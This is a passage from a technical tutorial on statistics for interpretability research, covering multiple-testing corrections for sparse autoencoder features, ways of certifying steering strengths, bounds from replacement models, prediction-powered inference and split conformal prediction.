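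Fresh prompts remove the selection bias but don't improve a bad selection rule. When *Null Controls* ranked features by how often they fire, every "most interpretable" feature had "the" as its top token. A valid interval for such a feature would do little to help someone looking for features that represent legal text.

The two sets of prompts also have to be independent. If the same 20 templates appear in both, a feature that happens to do well on those templates in the first set will do well again in the second, so all prompts from the same template or document should go into the same set. A researcher who dislikes the result on the fresh prompts and picks another feature has used those prompts for selection.

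When the total number of prompts is fixed, using separate prompts to choose the feature and steering strength leaves fewer for computing the confidence interval. If selection uses 500 of 1,000 prompts, the Hoeffding interval from the other 500 has a half-width of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 if all 1,000 were used for the interval.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

The alternative is to use all 1,000 prompts for both purposes and make the interval wide enough to allow for the selection. The chance that at least one of $M$ intervals misses its true value is at most the sum of the individual chances. This is the union bound. If each interval has an error probability of $\delta/M$, all of them are correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and so is the one for whichever feature the researcher picks. Hoeffding's half-width becomes

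$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 16,384 features, 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, it grows from 0.043 to about 0.082. The same correction works for the exact binomial interval:

| 95% interval for 30 changes in 1,000 prompts | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fixed in advance | 0 to 7.3% | 2.0 to 4.3% |
| Feature picked from 16,384 on the same prompts | 0 to 11.2% | 1.1 to 6.3% |

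The corrected exact interval for the feature with 53 changes is 2.6 to 9.3%, which includes the true 3%.

Hoeffding's half-width depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm, so a dictionary of 34 million features would widen it only to about 0.103. With more than 40 candidates, however, splitting the prompts in half gives a narrower Hoeffding interval, because $\ln(2M/\delta)$ then exceeds $2\ln(2/\delta)$. The union bound is more useful when the researcher wants to make claims about many features at once or cannot get more prompts.

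The union bound requires no assumption about how the features' scores are related, but the individual intervals must be reliable far into the tails. With 16,384 candidates, each interval may fail only about three times in a million. An interval based on the central limit theorem can be accurate at 95% confidence and badly wrong at that failure rate. The correction also has to include every feature the researcher examined on these prompts, so someone who scans 16,384 features and keeps the best 50 has to correct for all 16,384.

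### Reporting a list of features

A researcher who wants a list of important features may accept a few mistakes. But separate tests at the 5% level would produce too many, since 16,384 features that don't matter would yield about 819 false positives. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false entries in the reported list, where an empty list counts as zero. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) shows how to control it using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the feature does not matter, so a large value is evidence that it does. The capital from the betting method for monitoring results is an example.

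Suppose a feature "does not matter" if ablating it changes the top token on at most 1% of prompts. Before seeing any scores, the researcher decides to bet as though the rate were 3%. Each change multiplies the capital by $0.03/0.01 = 3$, and each unchanged token multiplies it by $0.97/0.99$. After 1,000 prompts, the e-value is about 520,000 if there were 30 changes, but only about 1,930 if there were 25.

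Wang and Ramdas's procedure, called e-BH after the older Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for p-values, sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest and finds

$$k^* = \max\left\{ k : \frac{k\, e_{[k]}}{K} \geq \frac{1}{\alpha} \right\},$$

where $e_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest. The researcher then reports the top $k^*$ features. With 16,384 candidates and an FDR limit of 5%, a feature needs an e-value of 327,680 to be the only discovery. The feature with 30 changes passes that test. The one with 25 changes makes the list only if at least 170 features have e-values as high as its own.

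*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) proves that e-BH works:

1. If the procedure reports $R$ features, each of them has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$.
2. A falsely reported feature $i$ adds $1/R$ to the false share of the list, and by step 1 this is at most $\alpha E_i / K$.
3. The expected false share is therefore at most the sum of $\alpha\, \mathbb{E}[E_i]/K$ over the $K_0$ features that don't matter. Each expectation is at most 1, so the total is at most $\alpha K_0/K$, which is no more than $\alpha$.

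The proof only adds up expectations, so the guarantee holds however the e-values depend on each other. This helps with dictionary features, because the researcher ablates them all on the same prompts and many of them fire together. Under the worst kind of dependence, the FDR of the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed the limit by a factor of about $\ln K$ (*Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values*, 2025). When the p-values are valid and their dependence is not too unfavorable, however, the ordinary procedure often makes more discoveries.

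According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the researcher can also monitor the e-values and stop at any time, and any set of $S$ features is a valid report if each has an e-value above $K/(S\alpha)$. The researcher may therefore leave out features that are hard to interpret, but the remaining ones must then pass a higher threshold.

### Six features in GPT-2 small

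Khera applies this method to ablations in a 2026 workshop paper, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. To test whether each feature is necessary for the model's behaviour, Khera compares the model with and without it and builds an e-value from the paired results. In GPT-2 small, on the same name-completion task that Asiaee used to certify circuits, e-BH selected six of 89 candidate features at an FDR limit of 5%. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task.

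With 89 candidates, each of six reported features needs an e-value of at least 297. Reporting only the five interpretable ones would require at least 356 for each. The limit applies only to selection among the 89, so if the researcher had used the same sentences to narrow the dictionary down to these candidates, e-BH would not correct for that step.

Khera also ran the procedure on an artificial task with known answers. It made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found features with large effects more often than those with small ones. Ten runs are too few to estimate the FDR precisely, but the proof doesn't depend on them. The results suggest that the procedure is conservative, so the 83 unreported features in GPT-2 may include some that matter.

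Khera compared e-BH with knockoffs, another method for controlling the FDR, which found no features on the same data. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature's activations. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original but no connection of its own to the outcome. The researcher fits a model to predict the outcome from originals and copies together, and computes for each feature

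$$W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde{Z}_j| ,$$

where $Z_j$ and $\tilde{Z}_j$ measure how important the original and the copy are to the prediction. For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are false. The usual rule, called knockoff+, selects every feature with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ with

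$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q .$$

Because of the 1 in the numerator, this rule selects either no features or at least $1/q$ of them, which is 20 at a limit of 5%. If Khera used this rule at that limit, the rule could not have selected six features, however strong the evidence. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for e-BH than the six-to-none result makes it seem.

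### Features that predict a label

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to select many more features. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE features in Pythia-70M and used them to predict whether people had labelled each of 4,096 film-review sentences positive or negative. At an FDR limit of 10%, the method selected 129 features, so by the rule above, at most 11 other features had equally large negative values of $W_j$.

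Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about the task and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. However, the method tests whether a feature is associated with a *human* label, given the other features. It doesn't use the language model's output, so it could select a feature that fires on "terrible" even if ablating that feature didn't change the output. The other 383 features aren't necessarily noise either, because the test may have been too weak to detect their association with the label.

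The 10% limit is only approximate here. *Panning for Gold* (2016), which developed this version of knockoffs, lets the outcome depend on the features in any way, but the method needs the features' distribution to build the copies. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, which is a poor match for activations that are often exactly zero. One selected feature was active only about 5% of the time.

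### Choosing a steering strength with Learn then Test

Choosing a steering strength raises the same problem, since each strength is a candidate and the best-looking one may owe its result to luck. Suppose a researcher wants to steer with the legal-text feature as strongly as possible, but the steering should damage at most 5% of answers. An answer counts as damaged if it is wrong and the unsteered model's answer was right. The framework Learn then Test, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, treats each strength as a hypothesis to test:

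1. Fix a list of strengths, here 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8.
2. For each strength, state the hypothesis that the damage rate is *above* 5%. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the strength.
3. Run all strengths on the same 1,000 prompts and compute a p-value for each. For a 0-or-1 score, it is the probability of seeing so few damaged answers if the true rate were 5%.
4. Apply a correction that limits the chance of certifying even one bad strength to $\delta$, here 5%.
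5. Choose any of the certified strengths.

Step 4 can use either of two corrections. Bonferroni's method divides $\delta$ by the number of strengths, so it certifies only strengths with a p-value of at most 0.01. Fixed-sequence testing goes through the strengths in an order chosen beforehand, such as weakest to strongest. It tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure.

| Strength | Damaged answers in 1,000 | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
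|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | below 0.0001 | certified | certified |
| 2 | 21 | below 0.0001 | certified | certified |
| 4 | 33 | 0.006 | certified | certified |
| 6 | 38 | 0.043 | not certified | certified |
| 8 | 61 | 0.95 | not certified | not certified |

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't require dividing $\delta$. The procedure can certify a strength whose true damage rate is above 5% only if the first such strength in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

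The argument works for any order and doesn't require damage to increase with strength, as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) also notes. If strength 2 were unusually harmful and strength 4 harmless, the procedure would stop at 2 and miss a usable setting, but the guarantee would still hold. To test steering in both directions, a researcher can start one sequence at the weakest positive strength and another at the weakest negative one, testing each at the 2.5% level. At that level, strength 6 would fail.

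In step 5, the researcher may use the same data to pick the certified strength that produces the most legal advice. The bound on damage remains valid because it holds for all certified strengths at once. But the measured amount of legal advice at the chosen strength is again the best of several, so it is biased upwards. To make a claim about the benefit too, the researcher needs either fresh prompts or a second hypothesis for every strength, for instance that the benefit is below some minimum. With a second hypothesis, a strength counts as certified only if the tests reject both hypotheses.

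### When damage rises steadily with strength

Conformal risk control is a less strict way to choose a setting. Suppose the options run from the strongest steering to none at all. The rule picks the strongest option $s$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(s) + 1 \right) \leq \alpha ,$$

where $L_i(s)$ is the damage to prompt $i$, between 0 and 1. The added 1 stands for the next user's prompt, in case steering damages it completely. With 1,000 prompts and $\alpha = 5\%$, a strength passes with up to 49 damaged answers, compared with 38 for fixed-sequence testing.

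Conformal risk control can be less strict than Learn then Test because its guarantee is weaker. Learn then Test gives 95% confidence that the chosen strength's damage rate is at most 5%. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the expected damage to the next prompt is at most 5%, averaged over the samples the researcher might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can lead to a strength with a higher damage rate.

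The guarantee also requires that stronger steering never does less damage to *any* prompt. The reason becomes clear in the proof in Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*:

1. Imagine that the researcher already knew the damage to the new prompt and picked the strongest option with average damage of at most $\alpha$ over all $n+1$ prompts. Call this the ideal choice.
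2. The prompts are exchangeable, so the new one is no different on average from the others. Its expected damage under the ideal choice is at most $\alpha$.
3. The actual rule assumes the worst about the new prompt. Any option it accepts would also have passed the test on all $n+1$ prompts, so the actual choice is never stronger than the ideal one.
4. If weaker steering never does more damage, the actual choice damages the new prompt no more than the ideal choice does. The expected damage is therefore at most $\alpha$.

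Without this property, step 4 fails, because the weaker choice might damage the new prompt more. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that the expected damage can then be arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows how the expected damage depends on the sample size. In a version of its example, 20 strengths each damage 8% of answers, independently of each other, and not steering damages none. With 100 prompts, any given strength has a 9% chance of looking safe enough to pass. The chance that at least one passes is about 85%, so the expected damage is 6.8% instead of the promised 5%. With 1,000 prompts, the expected damage is practically zero, because the rule almost always rejects all 20 strengths.

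In practice, steering effects often rise and then fall as strength increases. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) steered a reasoning model with SAE features and found that accuracy improved up to a certain strength and declined beyond it, so a loss that counts wrong answers would fall and then rise. At high strengths, the model produced many meaningless answers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, where weak steering fails to change the behaviour and strong steering degrades the model. Even if average damage rises steadily, a single prompt can violate the monotonicity condition, for example if a strength of 2 makes its answer wrong and a strength of 4 makes it right again.

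One remedy is to replace each prompt's damage at a given strength with the worst damage at that strength or any weaker one. This quantity never falls as strength increases, so the original guarantee applies. But if different prompts fail at different strengths, the replacement keeps counting each failure at all higher strengths, and the rule may reject strengths that are acceptable.

### Guarantees for damage that rises and falls

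Angelopoulos replaces the condition in step 4 with stability. A selection rule is $\beta$-stable if, when it runs without one prompt and is then scored on that prompt, the average damage is at most $\beta$ higher than for an ideal rule that sees all the prompts. If the ideal rule keeps the expected damage at or below $\alpha - \beta$, the actual rule keeps it at or below $\alpha$. When damage only rises with strength, $\beta$ is zero, and the theorem reduces to the original guarantee.

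For other kinds of damage, the researcher needs some bound on the instability. On a grid of settings that includes a completely safe one, Angelopoulos proves that the expected damage exceeds $\alpha$ by an amount that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Aldirawi and colleagues prove a similar bound with a simpler formula. For $m$ settings and scores between 0 and 1, the excess is at most

$$D(m, n) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n \ln(2m)}} .$$

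For five strengths plus no steering, and 1,000 prompts, Aldirawi and colleagues' bound on the excess is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for Angelopoulos's. To guarantee an expected damage of 5%, the researcher would have to set the rule's limit at about 0.8%, which allows only six damaged answers. Even the weakest strength, with 14 damaged answers, would fail. Learn then Test certified four strengths from the same data. Its guarantee allows a 5% chance of an unlucky sample in which damage could be much higher, but it is more practical for a low limit and a moderate sample. With 10,000 prompts, Aldirawi and colleagues' excess falls to 1.3 points. They also prove that no analysis of this selection rule can improve on the rate $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$ in general.

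Angelopoulos gives a much tighter bound for damage that changes smoothly. If the damage to a prompt changes by at most $L$ per unit of strength, and the average damage crosses $\alpha$ at a slope of at least $c$, the excess is at most $L/(c(n+1))$. With $L = 0.2$, $c = 0.05$ and 1,000 prompts, this is 0.4 points. The bound also requires that the average damage doesn't come close to $\alpha$ again at more aggressive settings, since one extra prompt could then change the chosen strength by a large amount. It can apply to a graded score, such as the change in the next-token distribution, but not to a 0-or-1 score, which jumps.

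### How frozen steering settings fare on new data

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tests carefully selected steering settings on a second sample. Raj steers four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along contrastive vectors rather than dictionary features. A contrastive vector is the average difference between the model's activations on answers that show a behaviour and answers that show its opposite. The seven behaviours include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination.

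For each model and behaviour, Raj first chose a layer, using only data on the behaviour. From a grid between −2 and 2, Raj then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping accuracy within a budget on three general tests. For a budget of 3 points, the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy had to be at least −3 points on every test. Raj then froze the layer and strength and measured everything again on new questions. A setting passed only if it had a clear effect on the behaviour and met the accuracy budget again.

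| Accuracy budget | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Passed both tests on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, the rule chose not to steer at all in the other 32 cases.

The average effect on behaviour hardly shrank, from a gain of 0.125 on the data Raj used for selection to 0.124 on the new data, even though the selection scanned every layer of each model and then tried nine strengths at each layer in a nine-layer window. Selection bias is small here because the effects are large compared with the noise. Accuracy held up less well. At the 1-point accuracy budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 met the budget again.

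These failures could occur even if steering did the models no harm. Choosing the most effective setting within the budget favours settings that only just meet it, and those can easily miss it on a second sample. The tests are also too small for such a tight budget. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, equally often for better and for worse. The standard error is then about 0.6 points, and the lower bound is roughly a point below the estimate. A setting with no true loss would meet the 1-point budget on a given test only about half the time, and it has to meet it on all three. Raj acknowledges that cautious bounds may explain part of the low survival rate.

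Raj's bounds are approximate because they come from the bootstrap, and the selection step doesn't correct for the number of strengths. The second sample makes up for the missing correction, but reporting the largest gain among the 43 survivors would introduce selection bias again. The budgets also cover only the three chosen tests. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, which weren't used for selection, fell by 10.2 points on average.

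### Recording the plan in advance

Correcting for 16,384 features or five strengths requires the researcher to know how many options they tried. Many choices, such as dropping odd prompts, switching scores or redefining what counts as damage, leave no record. With pre-registration, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, the analysis and the threshold for success before collecting the test data.

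*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026), another workshop paper, makes this the first stage of a procedure for testing claims about how networks work. Bugaud demonstrated the procedure on small recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed the thresholds set in advance. A reader who saw only the two successes could not tell how many hypotheses had been tested.

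The plan should also define "equal strength". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared edits that use the same SAE features but different activations for them. One edit took the activations from the SAE's encoder, and another recalculated them to fit the model's activation better. To compare them fairly, the team rescaled the second edit, either to the same length as the first or until it changed the next-token distribution by the same amount.

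In one experiment, researchers chose the features on earlier sentences, then fixed the new sentences and the analysis before measuring. On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the encoder's edit switched the preferred answer, for instance from "is" to "are", in 175 cases. When the two edits had equal lengths, the other edit failed to switch the answer in 11 of those cases. When they produced equal changes in the output, it switched the answer in all 175. A researcher who tried both definitions of equal strength and reported only one could therefore make the edits look either slightly different or identical.

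Zhang and colleagues state that their 95% intervals apply to each comparison separately. If a study made five independent comparisons, the chance that at least one interval missed the true value would be about 23%, so a reader who picks the most striking comparison still has to correct for the number of comparisons.

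## Using a replacement model or gradients as a cheaper stand-in

Every bound so far requires running the model itself with the intervention in place. Ablating each of 16,384 features on 1,000 prompts takes up to 16 million extra runs, though the researcher can skip prompts on which a feature doesn't fire. A replacement model or a prediction from gradients can supply many more scores with less compute, but the researcher then has to find out how far those scores are from the original model's.

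### What a replacement model keeps and changes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The replacement model keeps the original's attention layers and replaces each MLP's output with the sum of the contributions from the features that write to it. Later features read activations that already contain errors from earlier layers, so errors can accumulate.

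With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most probable next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard (the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence), so agreement may be higher on ordinary text. Still, a flip rate measured on the replacement would be hard to interpret, because on half of these prompts a flip would be a change away from a token that the original would not have chosen.

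To study a single prompt $p$, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version, the local replacement model. They run the original on $p$ and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on every other token) and the factors by which it rescales its activations. The local model holds both fixed. It also adds back the transcoder's error on $p$. For an ordinary transcoder, this means replacing the MLP with

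$$x \mapsto \mathrm{TC}(x) + \left[\, \mathrm{MLP}(x_p) - \mathrm{TC}(x_p) \,\right],$$

where $x_p$ is the MLP's input on the unedited prompt and the bracket is a constant. Every activation and output on $p$ then equals the original's exactly.

This match is no evidence that the stand-in responds to ablation as the original does, because the same correction would make *any* function agree with the MLP at $x_p$. Suppose an MLP outputs the larger of two feature activations, $\max(a, b)$, and a transcoder approximates it by $0.9a$. On a prompt with $a = b = 2$, the MLP outputs 2 and the transcoder 1.8, so the error term is 0.2 and the corrected stand-in also outputs 2. After the researcher ablates the first feature, the original still outputs 2, because $b$ is still 2, but the stand-in outputs only the error term, 0.2. If the top token changes whenever this output falls below 1, the ablation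 changes the top token only in the stand-in.

Frozen attention causes another kind of mismatch. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where some models predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. Ablating a feature for "Aunt" might change where the original model attends, but the local replacement model would still attend to "Sally" because its attention is fixed.

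Separately trained language models can also give similar answers but respond differently to interventions. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how the answers shifted. For the median pair of models, one model's answers explained 72% of the variance in the other's answers, but its shifts explained only 45% of the variance in the other's shifts. Some of the similarity in answers reflects that both models tend to be right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the variance explained in answers was 66% over all questions, but 42% for the "true" questions alone and 35% for the "false" ones. The researchers deleted text, not features, so the result is only an analogy for replacement models.

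### The transfer bound

Let $Y_M$ and $Y_R$ be the scores of the original and the replacement on the same prompt under the same intervention. Their average effects differ by $\mathbb{E}[Y_M - Y_R]$. On every prompt, $Y_M - Y_R$ lies between $-|Y_M - Y_R|$ and $|Y_M - Y_R|$, so the same is true of the averages:

$$|\theta_M - \theta_R| \leq \mathbb{E}\,|Y_M - Y_R| .$$

For token flips, the right-hand side is the share of prompts on which one model flips and the other doesn't. Asiaee's fidelity, which is 1 minus the expected disagreement between two models' outputs under matching interventions, can bound this share. If both models have the same top token before the ablation, one can flip without the other only if their top tokens differ afterwards. A certified fidelity of 99% would then put the two flip rates within one percentage point of each other.

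Suppose a researcher ablates the legal-text feature in a stand-in on about 37,000 prompts and finds a flip rate of 3%, within 0.2 points at 97.5% confidence. The researcher also runs the stand-in and the original model on 1,000 further prompts, and they disagree on 8. The disagreement rate is then at most about 1.6% by the exact binomial method, also at 97.5% confidence. Adding the two margins gives a range of 1.2 to 4.8% for the original model's flip rate, with 95% confidence overall.

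However, the researcher has run the original model on 1,000 prompts anyway. If 30 of them flipped, those runs alone give an interval of 2.0 to 4.3%, which is narrower and doesn't involve the stand-in. The transfer bound gives a narrower interval only if the models almost never disagree. With no disagreements in 1,000 prompts, it would give 2.4 to 3.6%, but with four or more, testing the original directly gives the narrower interval.

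The bound is wide because it allows for all disagreements going in the same direction. It is most useful when someone can put an upper limit on the disagreement without running the original model many times. Formal verification can prove how far a transcoder's output differs from its MLP's, but this doesn't by itself limit the effect of that difference on later layers and the final token.

### How closely current stand-ins match

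Ameisen and colleagues tested their local replacement models by changing a feature in both the replacement and the original model, then comparing the resulting changes in later activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 would have an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the mismatch could be entirely in direction. Over further layers, the errors compounded, and the sizes of the changes became much less accurate than their directions. The team suspects that the fixed rescaling factors caused this. For this test, they froze attention in the original model as well, so the figures leave out any mismatch that arises when an edit redirects attention.

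Another test ablated features in the original model on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the replacement model had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough to decide which features to test first. But a rank correlation ignores the size of effects, so it can't support a bound.

A better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make a better stand-in. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a replacement for the MLP from its own neurons. For each token, they kept only the 50 or so most active neurons and applied a trained linear map to their activations. On Gemma 3 4B and several other models, this reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did but kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. Part of this advantage may come from training the linear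 map partly to match those probabilities.

The same paper also compared slopes, which determine how a layer responds to small edits. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons matched the full MLP's slopes at least as well as the transcoder did, even without the linear map. Most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. These made up over half of all feature activations in late layers, but a much smaller share in early ones. The other features matched the slopes poorly and varied more between training runs. A stand-in that works well for one feature may therefore work badly for another in the same dictionary.

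These results concern activations, slopes and unedited outputs, so a researcher who wants to use the transfer bound still has to measure how often the *scores* disagree under the intervention being studied.

### A certificate for predictive loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, apply the same inequality to a different quantity. Their stand-in is a language model that runs from an SAE's reconstruction, restricted to a pool of $P$ features from a dictionary of $m$. Instead of an intervention's effect, they bound the original model's expected loss $R(M)$, which measures in bits how improbable the model finds the actual next token. They first mix the model's predictions with a uniform guess so that the loss can't exceed a maximum $B$. With $N$ test sequences, their bound is

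$$R(M) \leq \hat{R}_{\text{stand-in}} + \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{loss}} + \eta B + \frac{B}{\sqrt{2N}} \left( \sqrt{S + \ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}} \right), \qquad S = P \ln\frac{em}{P} .$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{stand-in}}$ is the stand-in's measured loss, $\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{loss}}$ is the average difference in loss between the model with and without the SAE, and $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need features outside the pool. The "Sparse Semantic Dimension" $S$ comes from a union bound over all possible pools of $P$ features.

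For Gemma-2B and 70,000 sequences, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. About 6.5 bits of the bound come from the complexity penalty. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound on the loss of a fixed model. By their figures, it would add less than 0.1 bits to a measured loss of around 7. They accept the looser bound because they want to connect a model's performance on new text to the sparsity of its features.

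The certificate concerns how well the intact model predicts text and does not compare it with an ablated one. A model can have a low loss whether or not ablating its legal-text feature changes the top token. The union bound covers pools that leave out a particular feature, but only in the model with the SAE spliced in. A margin of 6.5 bits would also hide almost any effect a single feature could have on the average loss.

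### Correcting a cheap prediction

A better way to use a stand-in is to estimate its average error and subtract it, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average a cheap prediction $f$ over many prompts $\tilde{X}_1, \dots, \tilde{X}_N$, then add the mean error measured on a smaller sample with true scores:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( Y_i - f(X_i) \right) .$$

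The expected value is $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \theta$, however bad the predictions are. For large samples, a 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ and $\sigma^2_f$ are the variances of the errors and of the predictions.

In the example, suppose that only the original flipped on five of the eight disagreements, and only the stand-in flipped on the other three. The mean error is then +0.2 points, so the estimate is 3.2%. The error has a variance of about 0.008, compared with 0.029 for the flips, and the interval is ±0.6 points instead of the ±1.1 from testing the original alone. As a rule of thumb from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the required number of true scores falls by about $R^2$, the share of their variance that the predictions explain, which would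 be about 74% here.

This gain disappears with Hoeffding's inequality, which accounts for the range of the errors but not their variance. An error $Y - f$ is a difference between two scores, so its range is twice that of a score, and the half-width at 1,000 prompts is 8.6 points instead of 4.3. It would still be 8.6 if the stand-in had never been wrong. Prediction-powered inference can therefore help only with a bound that accounts for the errors' small variance.

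Even then, a strict guarantee can cancel the gain when effects are rare. The normal approximation behind the ±0.6 is unreliable with only eight disagreements. The betting method avoids that approximation, and with well-chosen bets fixed in advance, it gives an interval of about 2.0 to 4.4%, practically the same as the exact interval from the original alone.

The gain is easier to keep for common effects. For example, with a flip rate of 60% on 1,000 firing prompts, a better stand-in might err on 40 of them, 20 in each direction. A betting interval then puts the mean error within about 2.0 points of zero. If the stand-in also runs on 100,000 other firing prompts, its sampling error adds about 0.35 points, for a total half-width of 2.3 points. The exact interval from the original model alone has a half-width of 3.1 points.

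*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes it a condition of validity that the predictions are not fitted to the prompts used for the correction, since otherwise the errors on those prompts would be smaller than the errors elsewhere. Bad predictions don't make the interval invalid, but they can make it wider than direct testing would. *PPI++* (2023) largely avoids this widening by multiplying $f$ by a weight estimated from the data. At a weight of 0, the predictions drop out and the method reduces to direct testing.

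### When a stand-in saves work

The saving also depends on cost. Let $c$ be the cost of scoring a prompt with the stand-in, as a fraction of the cost with the original. If the researcher divides a fixed budget optimally between the two samples, the large-sample interval is narrower than from direct testing when

$$\sqrt{c}\;\sigma_f + \sqrt{1 + c}\;\sigma_{Y-f} < \sigma_Y .$$

If the stand-in disagrees with the original on 8 of every 1,000 prompts and the flip rate is 3%, it saves compute only if it needs less than about 18% as much as the original. A replacement model with millions of features may not need less compute than the original. The local version also needs an unedited run of the original on every prompt, so it can save only the ablated runs, and for zero-ablation only those on prompts where the feature fires.

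Gradients are more promising when there are many features to test. For a single feature, a backward pass takes more compute than the ablated run it replaces, but the slopes from one pass can be used for every feature in the dictionary at that layer. The researcher could predict a flip whenever the estimated change is large enough to put the second most probable token ahead of the first. Guo and colleagues found that gradient estimates usually get the sign of an ablation's effect right. Their finding doesn't establish how often the flip predictions would be correct, but the measured correction accounts for errors in those predictions.

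## Predicting the effect on a single new prompt

An interval for the average effect does not bound the effect of ablation on a single prompt. A prediction interval is a range that contains the score of a single new prompt with a stated probability. It is often unnecessary, because anyone who has the prompt can run the model with and without the edit and measure the effect. A prediction is useful when a decision has to be made before the second run, as when a system must decide immediately whether to steer, or when judging the outcome takes a lot of work, as when a lawyer has to read every answer.

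### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any predictor of the effect into an interval with guaranteed coverage, even if the predictor is poor. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the standard recipe. Let the score $Y$ be the total variation distance between the next-token distributions before and after the edit:

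1. Fit a predictor $f(x)$ on one set of prompts. It may use anything that is available before the edited run, such as the feature's activation or a gradient estimate.
2. On $n$ other prompts, the calibration set, measure the effect and compute the errors $R_i = |Y_i - f(X_i)|$.
3. Sort the errors and take the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.
4. For a new prompt $x$, report the interval $f(x) \pm \hat{q}$.

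With 999 calibration prompts and 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 0.08 and the predicted effect on a new prompt is 0.20, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28.

The coverage guarantee needs only exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration prompts and the new one doesn't depend on their order:

1. Imagine computing the error for the new prompt as well. The predictor came from other prompts, so all 1,000 errors are exchangeable.
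2. If there are no ties, the new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.
3. The new error is within the cut-off exactly when its rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 95%.

Ties can only increase the coverage. A bad predictor makes the interval wide but doesn't invalidate it. When $k$ is larger than $n$, the cut-off is infinite, so a finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration prompts.

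### Coverage with the calibration set at hand

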